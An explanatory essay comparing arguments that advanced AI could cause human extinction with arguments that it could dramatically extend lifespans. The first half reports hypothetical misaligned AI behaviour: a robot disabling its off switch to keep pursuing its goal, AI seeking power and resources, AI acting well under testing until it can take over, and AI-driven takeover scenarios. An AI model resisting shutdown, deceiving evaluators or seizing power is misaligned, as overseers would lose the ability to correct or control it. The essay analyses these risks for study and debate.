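# Human extinction and dramatic life extension from advanced AI: the arguments for and against

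## What exactly do the two scenarios claim?

There are two predictions about how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change the future of human life. One is that AI far more capable than people could kill everyone, or that people could use it to do so. The other is that such AI could find out how to slow, stop or reverse ageing, and people would live many decades longer than they do now. Some researchers take both seriously and weigh one against the other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing such AI to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", the condition being ordinary human mortality.

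Each prediction bundles several claims together, and someone who accepts one of them need not accept the rest.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, though researchers set different thresholds. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, sets it at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the level of a well-educated adult and proposes measuring it with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), expert surveys have often asked about machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human.

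Depending on the definition, AGI may already exist. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), the journalist George Musser attributes part of the disagreement to people confusing generality with level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can't do anything else, whereas the first large language models, which learned to predict the next word in a text, were general but barely articulate.

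Both scenarios usually concern superintelligence, which goes beyond AGI and far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Genewein and colleagues require such a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and to finish in a tenth of the time or less. They add that even this system would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would "cure" ageing.

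### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Human extinction means the death of every human being. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes it from two outcomes often discussed with it. In an irreversible civilisational collapse, some people would survive but could never rebuild a viable civilisation. Under permanent disempowerment, people might be numerous and prosperous, but they would have no real influence over the direction of civilisation and no way to regain it. All three count as existential catastrophes, which are permanent losses of most of humanity's future prospects.

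Evidence that AI could cause one of these outcomes does little to establish another. If an AI-directed cyberattack shut down electricity and payments across the world for a year, billions might die and governments might fall. But people live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so, as Sienicki and Sienicki argue, something else would have to kill the survivors for humanity to go extinct. A claim of irreversible collapse would also need more evidence, since a society that has not recovered after fifty years might still recover after two hundred.

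Disempowerment also differs from extinction. An AI that controlled the world might kill people, neglect them or keep them alive. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) allow for extinction immediately after an AI takeover, extinction later, and survival in a permanently far worse condition. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) treats "disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe" as a separate premise, which someone could reject if they expected the AI systems in charge to create a good future. Extinction cannot be more probable than a permanent loss of human influence, because extinction would itself be such a loss.

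Figures that sound alike can therefore refer to different events. Growiec and Prettner report that "p(doom)" typically means the probability of human extinction within this century. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, write instead about "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans. "Almost all" can still leave many survivors, since about 80 million people would remain if 99% of the world's population died.

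### Four claims about longer life

Three measures help distinguish the longevity claims. The mortality hazard is the chance of dying within a year for someone alive at its start. Life expectancy is the average number of years people would live under a given set of hazards. Official figures usually assume that a single year's hazards never change, as the Global Burden of Disease paper *Global, regional, and national trends in the morbidity gap* does. If medicine keeps improving, newborns will on average live longer than the official figure. Maximum lifespan is the greatest age that any member of a species has reached.

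The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey writes in *Escape Velocity* (2004) that, at the ages when most people die, the hazard (the yearly risk of death) rises by about 10% with each year of age. If 1,000 people reach 60 with a hazard of 1%, it rises to 1.1% at 61, 1.21% at 62 and about 6.7% at 80. They live another 21 years on average, and about one of them is still alive at 103. If the hazard instead stayed at 1% for ever, growing older would no longer make death more likely. Everyone would still die eventually, but they would live about another 100 years on average, and one of the thousand would live to about 750.

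| What changes at 60 | Hazard at 60 | Yearly rise in hazard | Average years still to live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 10% | 21 |
| Medicine halves the hazard at every later age | 0.5% | 10% | 27 |
| Ageing slows | 1% | 5% | 30 |
| Ageing stops | 1% | None | 100 |

The numbers are illustrative, though the top row is close to the 21.7 years that *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) uses for Americans aged 60.

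**Curing particular diseases** lowers the hazard but doesn't stop it rising with age. A person saved by a cancer drug at 80 still faces heart disease and dementia at 81, so halving every cause of death adds only six years in the example. Antibiotics added more because infections used to kill many people young. *Emerging rejuvenation strategies* (Zhang, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) credits them with several decades of extra life.

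**Slowing ageing** means that damage to the body builds up more slowly. Scott and colleagues model this by multiplying a person's age by a constant. With a constant of 0.5, an 80-year-old has the health and risk of death of a 40-year-old today. With a constant of zero, neither depends on age. Slowing that begins at 60 adds nine years in the table, while the same treatment from early adulthood could add many decades.

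**Reversing ageing**, or rejuvenation, means repairing existing damage. Zhang and colleagues define it as a "robust, sustained, and systemic" fall in biological age, which is the age indicated by the body's condition rather than by date of birth. Making a single organ younger would therefore not qualify. In the example, an 80-year-old has about 8 years left on average. A treatment that lowered their hazard of death to that of a 60-year-old would raise this to 21 years, with ageing then resuming as before. Several invertebrates reverse their ageing naturally, but rejuvenation in mammals remains limited and requires strong experimental interventions, according to *Rejuvenation in invertebrates and their relevance for ageing biology* (Wurtz, Amiel and Röttinger, 2026).

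**Longevity escape velocity** is the pace of progress at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year, whatever the treatments are. De Grey estimated that if medicine cut the hazard at every age by about 10% a year, each year of progress would cancel a year of ageing. The hazard for the sixty-year-olds in the example would then stay near 1%, but only while progress continued. During a ten-year pause, it would climb to 2.6%.

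Dramatic life extension means raising life expectancy by many decades, more than curing individual diseases would. Evidence that AI speeds up the search for a cancer drug therefore supports a much weaker claim.

### The two chains of events

Each scenario is a chain in which every step presupposes the ones before it. The extinction chain runs as follows:

1. Developers build very capable AI.
2. The AI has goals that conflict with human survival, or people with such goals control it.
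3. The AI or its users gain enough power to act on those goals worldwide.
4. Nobody stops them in time.
5. Nobody survives.

The longevity chain starts in the same place:

1. Developers build very capable AI.
2. The AI finds out how to alter human ageing.
3. The resulting treatments work in people.
4. The treatments pass clinical trials, and regulators approve them.
5. The treatments reach most people.

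Besides the opening step, both chains assume that greater intelligence can quickly produce large physical effects, whether weapons or medicines. Extinction also requires governments, companies and engineers to fail to stop a danger, while long life for most people requires hospitals, regulators and manufacturers to do their jobs. Slow clinical trials would delay a drug but not an AI that ignored the law.

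The scenarios also differ in what happens if every step but the last occurs. Some people would still live much longer in the longevity scenario, while the extinction scenario would end in a catastrophe with survivors. Extinction would also put an end to life extension, however far it had progressed.

### Multiplying steps and adding routes

The probability of a whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, where each step's probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the extinction chain for an AI with harmful goals of its own. There is an 80% chance that developers build very capable AI this century. If they do, there is a 30% chance that it has harmful goals. An AI with such goals has a 50% chance of gaining worldwide power. There is then a 50% chance that nobody stops it and, if nobody does, a 40% chance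 that nobody survives. The product is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.024, or 2.4%.

Multiplying in this way does not assume that the steps are independent, as Sienicki and Sienicki note of their own calculation. The conditional probabilities already account for the dependence. The result will be wrong if someone uses an unconditional probability instead. For example, engineers can switch off almost any AI system in use today, so the chance that nobody could stop an AI picked at random might be well under 1%. The calculation needs the chance that nobody could stop an AI that has already gained worldwide power, which should be far higher.

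A long list of steps also doesn't make an outcome improbable by itself. Someone could split the 50% for "gains worldwide power" into an 80% chance that the AI tries and a 62.5% chance that it succeeds if it tries. The chain would then have six steps, but its probability would still be 2.4%.

Separate routes to the same outcome add to its probability. Suppose that people who use AI to kill contribute another 0.6%, calculated from a separate chain of probabilities. The total is then 3%, if no case is counted twice. Critch and Tsimerman offer a way to avoid double counting. They sort imagined disasters into five categories according to who intended to kill: no one, a state, an institution, individuals or the AI itself. Each disaster goes into the first category that fits. In their example of a disaster that nobody intended, machines come to run the economy, solar panels replace farmland because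 they earn more, and people starve. An objection to the idea of an AI with murderous goals does not apply to this route. Their list omits extinction through falling birth rates, so even the total for all five categories would not cover every way in which humanity could end.

Each possible route also adds to the overall chance of longevity, since AI might help with several kinds of treatment. But some of those treatments might arrive without advanced AI, and then only the difference AI makes can be credited to it.

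Either scenario is hard to motivate if its steps are hard to support with argument and evidence. This is different from being improbable. An estimate of 2.4%, for example, can rest on good evidence at every step. Some steps in a chain can also have better support than others. Decades of clinical trials show how often promising drugs fail in people, which bears directly on the longevity chain. No AI has gained worldwide power, so that step of the extinction chain depends much more on argument.

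## Why do some researchers expect advanced AI to cause human extinction?

In 2023, hundreds of scientists and other public figures signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, on the importance of reducing the risk of extinction from AI. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom Critch and Tsimerman describe as the three most cited AI researchers in history. The statement was one sentence long and gave no reasons.

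Researchers' most detailed arguments concern an AI with goals of its own. A very capable AI could have almost any goal, and most goals would give it reasons to gain power and to stop people from interfering. Developers don't know how to ensure that an AI has the goals they choose. If they get this wrong with an AI that can outmanoeuvre everyone else, people will lose control for good and may all die, even if the AI doesn't hate anyone. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) quotes a warning from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, that such an AI would wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations".

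### Intelligence and goals can vary independently

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the "orthogonality thesis" because intelligence and final goals are like the perpendicular axes of a graph, on which a possible agent could sit at nearly any point. He therefore argues that nobody should rely on the common expectation that a sufficiently intelligent machine would understand that killing people is wrong, and so not do it.

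By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An AI that is very skilled at these might know exactly which actions people consider murder, and use that knowledge only to predict how they would react. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives the simpler example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. Greater intelligence would make the program better at losing, but wouldn't make it start trying to win or to reduce poverty.

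Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower thesis that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both as theoretical constructions and as physical systems.

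The thesis is about what is possible, and it leaves open whether the AI systems that companies build will tend to have decent goals. In 2012, before developers trained AI on vast amounts of human writing, Bostrom suspected that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would be easier to build in than human values. Such training gives a model detailed knowledge of human values, but on Bostrom's view an AI could have that knowledge without being motivated by it.

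An AI can have a goal without having feelings, as long as it makes and carries out plans that promote some outcomes over others. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recalls that his main argument against the danger in early 2025 was that an AI couldn't want to kill everyone unless it was capable of wanting things. But a chess program that may want nothing in the human sense can still plan ten moves ahead and beat human players.

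### Why a harmless goal could make an AI resist shutdown

Even if a superintelligence could have almost any final goal, its behaviour may be partly predictable, because agents with very different final goals often have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. Bostrom called this "instrumental convergence", and he credits the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with two pioneering papers on it in 2008.

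Omohundro (2016) points out in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a robot plays no chess while it is off, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to keep people from turning it off. In a made-up example, suppose that the robot always chooses the action with the highest expected number of future wins, and that its owners plan to switch it off for good tonight. If it lets them, it will win no more games. If it keeps running, it will win another 10,000. Trying to disable the switch has a 10% chance of success, which gives the robot an expected 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 more wins. It therefore tries, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving and it isn't afraid of anything.

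Whether the robot would resist depends on its goal and on why its owners are switching it off. A robot that cared only about the game in progress would have no reason to resist once that game was over. Nor would a robot that wanted chess robots in general to win, if its owners had an equally good replacement ready. The original robot would have a reason to cooperate if its owners were switching it off for repairs that would raise its future wins to 12,000. But if they meant to reprogram it to play draughts, it would have a reason to resist, because it would win no more chess games. Bostrom considers preserving one's goals an even more basic motive than survival, at least for software that can copy itself.

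He also expects many agents to have reasons to improve their own thinking, develop better technology and acquire resources. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, explains that the chess robot could use more computing power, as well as money for chess books and tutors. Copies of itself in different places would make the loss of any one less serious.

Even an AI with a modest goal might have reason to acquire more resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make only 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to keep checking that there were 32. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the AI would continue unless another action served its goal better.

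People could get in the way of such an AI because they might switch it off and because their bodies and surroundings contain resources it could use. The AI might cooperate as long as cooperation helped. Bostrom warns that the behaviour of an AI with the goal of calculating pi "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating. People could have learned little from its earlier good conduct about what it would do once it was strong enough.

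OpenAI observed something similar on a very small scale when it trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but gave neither team any reward for touching the objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. When the seekers learned to get over the barricades with ramps, the hiders learned to take the ramps first and lock them away. Controlling the objects was useful to both teams. But the environment was simple, it isn't clear how much planning the agents did, and nobody was training them to leave the objects alone.

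Bostrom himself notes that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks advanced technology or faces equally powerful rivals. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if power is useful for an agent's goals, the agent may not pursue it at humanity's expense.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Reasons to seek power don't lead to catastrophe if developers never build an AI that acts on them, or if they notice the problem and fix it. Joseph Carlsmith accounted for these possibilities in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in April 2021. He divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones held.

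| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and understand how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
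| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's first premise is that it will become feasible to build AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. He gave this a 65% probability more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Someone who now considers it certain, and keeps his other numbers, would get 7.9% by multiplying the probabilities of all the premises.

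Many of the jobs that people want AI to do seem to require planning and a broad understanding of the world, which gives developers an incentive to build AI with these abilities. MIRI's *The Problem* adds that the leading AI companies openly aim to build AI that can do anything a human can. Carlsmith leaves a 20% chance that the incentive won't hold, mostly because collections of specialised systems might do the work just as well.

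**Difficulty of alignment.** An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Carlsmith compares a misaligned AI to an employee who steals from the company, and an incompetent one to an employee who gives a bad presentation. The danger comes from misaligned systems that also seek power. Many others would pose no threat to humanity, such as one that ran an electricity grid and neglected one of two towns during storms.

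Developers may create such systems by accident, because they usually have to reward something measurable that only roughly matches what they want. In one experiment, an AI rewarded for hitting targets along a boat race course learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly. Another AI learned to place a robotic hand so that it only looked to human judges as if it were grasping an object. Developers can easily correct such mistakes in weak systems, but they would find it much harder with an AI whose actions they couldn't follow. Carlsmith still gave this premise less than a 50% chance. Training might remove most of the tendency to seek power, and a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually encounters.

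**Serious damage.** A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller incidents first, which he calls "warning shots", and these might lead developers to fix the problem. But if developers penalise an AI for lying, it may learn only to avoid the lies they can detect. More capable systems would also be better at judging what they could get away with, so incidents might become rarer even if the systems were no safer. And if the most cautious companies held back, less cautious ones could go ahead and pressure the rest to follow.

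**Disempowerment.** After a trillion-dollar disaster, governments might ban the AI systems responsible, and Carlsmith thinks people would more likely than not keep control. But he worries that the systems would be working against them, unlike radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or evade the people cleaning it up. People could also lose control without a single AI conquering the world, just as the future of chimpanzees depends on humans even though no single human rules over them.

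**Catastrophe.** Carlsmith gave this premise 95% after relatively little thought, as he acknowledges.

The fifth premise concerns only disempowerment, the sixth concerns how much of humanity's future would be lost, and none of the six is that everyone dies. Extinction comes up as one possible result of the struggle for power, in which AI systems might use means such as hacking, persuasion or the sale of useful services. Estimating the probability of extinction by this route also requires an estimate of the chance that everyone dies if AI permanently disempowers humanity. If that chance were 50%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 5.4% in the fifth row would imply a 2.7% probability of extinction.

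Carlsmith rounded the product of his probabilities to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that didn't quite fit the premises. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood. When he entered low and high values for every premise, the results ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a single failure to be fatal

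Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, every human will die.

Part of their case is that developers "grow" modern AI rather than craft it. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* contrast this with traditional software, in which programmers write the instructions themselves. A large AI model contains billions of numbers or more, which start out more or less random. During training, a program measures how far the model's output falls short of some target and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that should improve the score. The program repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, a huge number of times. Developers choose the training material and the scoring but not the final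 numbers, and for the most part they can't tell from those numbers what the model's goals are.

Training therefore selects for behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose developers reward a chatbot whenever users rate its answers as helpful. A chatbot that aimed to help people would score well, but so would one that aimed to win their approval. The two might behave differently only when a troubled user preferred flattery to help. Soares sees signs of this problem in existing chatbots, and IT Brief New Zealand quotes him as saying that developers "don't get what they trained for".

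The book also draws an analogy with evolution. Human ancestors who liked sweet food got more energy and had more surviving children. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. People had acquired a taste for sweetness itself, and new technology let them satisfy it without getting the energy that had made it useful. Similarly, an AI might behave helpfully throughout its training and then, once it had the powers of a superintelligence, prefer something that no developer had imagined. Yudkowsky and Soares think it very unlikely that living, healthy people would be the best means of satisfying such preferences, though others think an AI might spare humanity.

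Misaligned goals would be less alarming if developers could correct them afterwards. Engineers made aeroplanes safer by studying crashes and improving the next design, but AI developers can learn this way only while their systems are too weak to take over the world. Their methods must work the first time on a system that is strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

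Tests on weaker systems may also be a poor guide to how stronger ones will behave. A weak AI has little to gain from rebelling, because it would fail. A stronger one might succeed, and it might recognise a test and behave well until the test was over. If it then took control, nobody could retrain it. This reasoning is most persuasive if AI moves quickly from correctable to unstoppable. If the change were gradual, and trustworthy AI systems could be used to contain each new one, people might survive several failures and learn from them.

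### Why they are nearly certain and Carlsmith is not

Soares had earlier explained his disagreements with Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, where he gave his own probabilities for a three-premise version of the argument from the appendix to Carlsmith's report.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI systems that plan become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
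| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 35% | 95% |
| Dangerous ones disempower humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | 77% |

Most of the disagreement would remain if both men assumed that such AI will arrive by 2070. Carlsmith's figures would then imply a 7% chance of catastrophe and Soares's a 90% chance. Comparing them this way is also closer to the claim in the book's title, which is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence. They differ most on the third premise, about whether people could stay in control of a world that contained dangerous systems.

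Soares expects an advanced AI to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. He thinks it would mainly need to be very good at thinking. It could earn money online and hire people to do physical work, and it might design technology that could kill everyone. People disagree about whether the physical world would allow this.

He also expects AI's abilities to rise in jumps. He writes that he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds. Carlsmith found this comparison fairly convincing but pointed out that new technologies often start out poor and improve step by step. The first powered aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time to build ones that could cross the Atlantic.

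If abilities do jump, there may be few useful warning shots. A warning shot would have to come from an AI powerful enough to cause a frightening disaster but too weak to take over, and Soares thinks few systems would fall within that range. He also doesn't expect governments and companies to respond well to any warnings they do get. Carlsmith's list of premises presents catastrophe as something that happens only if many things go wrong, whereas Soares thinks survival is the outcome that depends on many things going right. For related reasons, he distrusts estimates made by multiplying long chains of probabilities.

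He called his figures quick estimates and thought 77% was probably too low. Most of the remaining chance of survival came from the possibility that AI would take longer to develop than he expected. He presented his views on strategic advantage and jumps in ability as background beliefs and did not try to prove them. A Lawfare review of the book argues that it leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

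*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, illustrates how competition could make such a failure more likely. In its "race" ending, a fictional American company keeps using an AI despite evidence that it is misaligned, because a Chinese rival is close behind. The AI's successors win the trust of governments, build a robot economy that doesn't depend on people, and then kill humanity.

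### Routes that need no misaligned AI

Competition could be deadly even if every AI did what its operators wanted. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote a paper for people who hear warnings about extinction and ask "But how?" Their taxonomy sorts disasters by who intended to kill, and four of its five categories don't require an AI with murderous goals. Gowers reports that in 2026 Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. One of his reasons was the risk that AI could kill everyone.

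The clearest example of a disaster without misalignment is a war between states. In this scenario, countries use fleets of drones to guard their borders and program them to strike back whenever an enemy crosses certain lines. Political leaders tighten the rules to look tough. One violation sets off a counterattack, which crosses another line and sets off a larger one. Leaders find it hard to back down without seeming weak, and the drones keep following their instructions and fighting as the populations they were meant to defend die out.

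In another scenario, robotics companies become self-sufficient and powerful enough to defend themselves, and many of their employees become more loyal to them than to their countries. Companies and governments start fighting, and one company uses a biological weapon. Critch and Tsimerman classify this as intentional killing by an institution, even if the company meant to kill only some people, because they count any disaster that began with an intent to kill as intentional. They also imagine small groups that want humanity to end and use AI to prepare an attack. In the remaining scenario where no AI intends to kill people, machines take over the economy and people starve because farming is no longer profitable.

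An AI's own goals matter most in the fifth category. In its story, a social media AI that learned from human behaviour has acquired something like a human desire to survive. It obtains the code of a more general AI, and the two systems take control of the internet and many of the world's robots. After a war, they keep the surviving humans comfortable and entertained. Humans go extinct later, when the systems have built an economy that no longer needs people and begin to use living things, including humans, as raw materials.

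Completely solving the alignment problem might prevent this last disaster, but not a war that people chose to fight with obedient machines. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities for the routes in their taxonomy. Most of their stories also don't describe literal extinction. The drone war kills "almost all humans", the biological attack kills most people, and the collapse of farming kills most of those who remain. Only the story about an AI with its own intent to kill describes the extermination of the survivors.

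## Why do others expect advanced AI to extend human life dramatically?

Some people who fear that AI could kill everyone also think it could give people far longer lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom condemns the rush to build superintelligence, but writes that the prospects for radical life extension "do look excellent" if someone builds an aligned one.

One argument is that if ageing is a physical process that people can alter, finding out how is a scientific problem, and AI that is better at science should solve it sooner. The first treatments would only have to keep people alive until better ones arrived.

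### Ageing varies between species, and researchers can change it

People's risk of death rises steeply with age, but *Hacking Aging* points out that no natural law requires this. In other species the risk may rise very slowly, stay level for long periods or fall with age. Naked mole rats have a constant mortality rate, according to *Computational systems biology approaches to cellular aging*. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei mentions turtles that live for 200 years and concludes that humans are not at some theoretical upper limit of lifespan.

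As Alon recounts in *Molecular Systems Biology at 20*, evolutionary theory in the 1950s predicted that there would be no simple way to extend an organism's life, but in the 1990s researchers discovered that changing a single gene could do it in worms or yeast. Many of the genes involved have close relatives in flies and mice.

Bennett (2026), in *We could soon radically extend the human lifespan. Here’s why we shouldn’t*, describes a later experiment in which American and Chinese scientists altered the genes of nematode worms and made them live five times as long as normal. According to Amodei, existing drugs raise maximum lifespan in rats by 25–50% with few ill effects. Restricting food also lengthens life in yeast, worms, flies and rodents, by postponing their decline rather than prolonging their frailty.

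It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to people. Nematodes normally live for only a few weeks, and Bennett warns against expecting humans to live to 500. De Grey (2006), in *Modest and dramatic human life extension*, argues that the best restricted diets add roughly the same amount of time, six months to a year, in every species. That is a large part of a rat's life but only about 1% of a human's. If drugs that imitate the diet follow the same pattern, they will add little to human lifespan.

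The differences between species are much larger but harder to copy. *Extending maximal human lifespan* attributes them to how quickly sources of damage build up in the body, a rate about ten million times slower in humans than in yeast. Evolution slowed this buildup by producing different bodies. Turtles that live 200 years show that such a lifespan is biologically possible, but not that a drug could give one to an adult human.

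De Grey thinks doctors could avoid this problem by repairing the body instead of redesigning it. He lists seven kinds of damage that accumulate with age, including lost cells, harmful cells that survive, and waste that builds up inside and between cells. People carry some of this damage from early in life, yet most feel little effect until about middle age. De Grey infers that the body copes with damage up to a threshold, so a treatment would only have to bring the damage back below that threshold. He proposes a different therapy for each kind.

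### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei, a former biologist who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes the best-known argument that AI could deliver such treatments quickly. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works on its own for weeks, and directs laboratory robots or human assistants. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

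Many biologists have doubted that AI would help them much, because it can analyse data but can't improve poor data. Amodei replies that he has in mind a "virtual biologist" that does the whole job, including designing experiments and inventing new instruments. Other optimists claim less. In FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz suggests that AI may compress years of forming hypotheses, analysing data and planning experiments into hours, though the experiments would still take time.

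Amodei's central claim is about major discoveries. He estimates that biologists make roughly one a year, and that these account for more than half of all progress in the field. Most are new ways of measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He argues that scientists would make them at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers, and he gives several reasons:

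- A very small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.
- Some came long after they were possible. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general.
- Successful projects often had little money, so a lack of ideas may have held the field back more than a lack of resources.
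- Many discoveries don't depend on one another, and a large workforce could pursue them at the same time.

If research moved at ten times the usual rate for 5 to 10 years, it would make 50 to 100 years of progress. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century". He is sceptical of a hundredfold speed-up because experiments on cells and animals take time and researchers have to do some of them in sequence.

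These reasons make a large speed-up plausible, but they don't establish a tenfold one. CRISPR looks overdue in hindsight, but researchers in the 1980s had no easy way to tell which of the many odd features of bacteria would prove useful. A cleverer researcher might have seen CRISPR's potential, as Amodei argues, but a few famous successes can't show how often extra cleverness would have helped.

Amodei then lists what a century of progress might bring, including the elimination of most cancer, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease and a doubling of the human lifespan to 150. Curing diseases such as cancer would not stop people ageing, so the doubling needs a separate argument, and for this he mostly extrapolates. He writes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling would be "on trend". He acknowledges that the earlier gain came mostly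 from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood, and that slowing ageing would take different methods. But he argues that smooth trends in complicated things usually result from many different causes, and that human scientists would probably have found some way to continue this one.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Dario Amodei said that if it would take people 100 years to double the average human lifespan, and AI can do a century's work in biology in 5 to 10 years, then a doubling in that time "is not at all crazy". PYMNTS reported his remarks in *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

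The weak point is the assumption that people would double lifespans in 100 years without AI. The same history supports much lower forecasts. Adding another 35 years to 75, instead of doubling it, gives 110. Progress has also slowed since doctors brought most infectious diseases under control. *Ray Kurzweil explains how AI makes radical life extension possible* (Kurzweil, 2024) notes that American life expectancy rose from about 39 to 49 between 1880 and 1900, but only from 74 to 76 between 1980 and 2000. A century of progress at the second rate would add only ten years, so even if AI compressed it into a decade, life expectancy would still be in the eighties.

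Amodei also admits that people might not know at first whether lifespans had doubled, since it takes decades to see how long treated people live. He guesses that researchers most need a reliable measure of how fast someone is ageing, so that they could test and improve treatments without waiting for patients to die. Drugs would have to be unable to improve that measure without making people healthier.

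### How imperfect treatments could be enough

Amodei writes that once people live to 150, medicine may reach escape velocity, and most people alive today could then live as long as they want. He adds that there is no guarantee this is biologically possible. The idea behind escape velocity is that a treatment that gives someone 20 more years also gives researchers 20 more years to find the next one.

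Suppose that a woman of 50 can expect to live another 30 years, and that each year she lives uses up one of them. (In reality it uses up somewhat less, because she has survived that year's risks.) Suppose also that medical progress adds two months to her remaining life expectancy in the first year, three in the second, four in the third and so on.

| Age | Gain over the next year | Time left | Time left if the gain stays at 2 months |
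|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 months | 30 years | 30 years |
| 55 | 7 months | 26 years 8 months | 25 years 10 months |
| 60 | 12 months | 25 years 5 months | 21 years 8 months |
| 65 | 17 months | 26 years 3 months | 17 years 6 months |
| 70 | 22 months | 29 years 2 months | 13 years 4 months |

Her time left shrinks until she is 60. Over the next year she gains 12 months, which cancels the year she ages, and after that she gains more than she loses. At 71 she has 30 years left, the same as at 50. If the gain had stayed at two months a year, she would have lived to 86. If it had stopped growing at six months a year, she would have lived to about 108.

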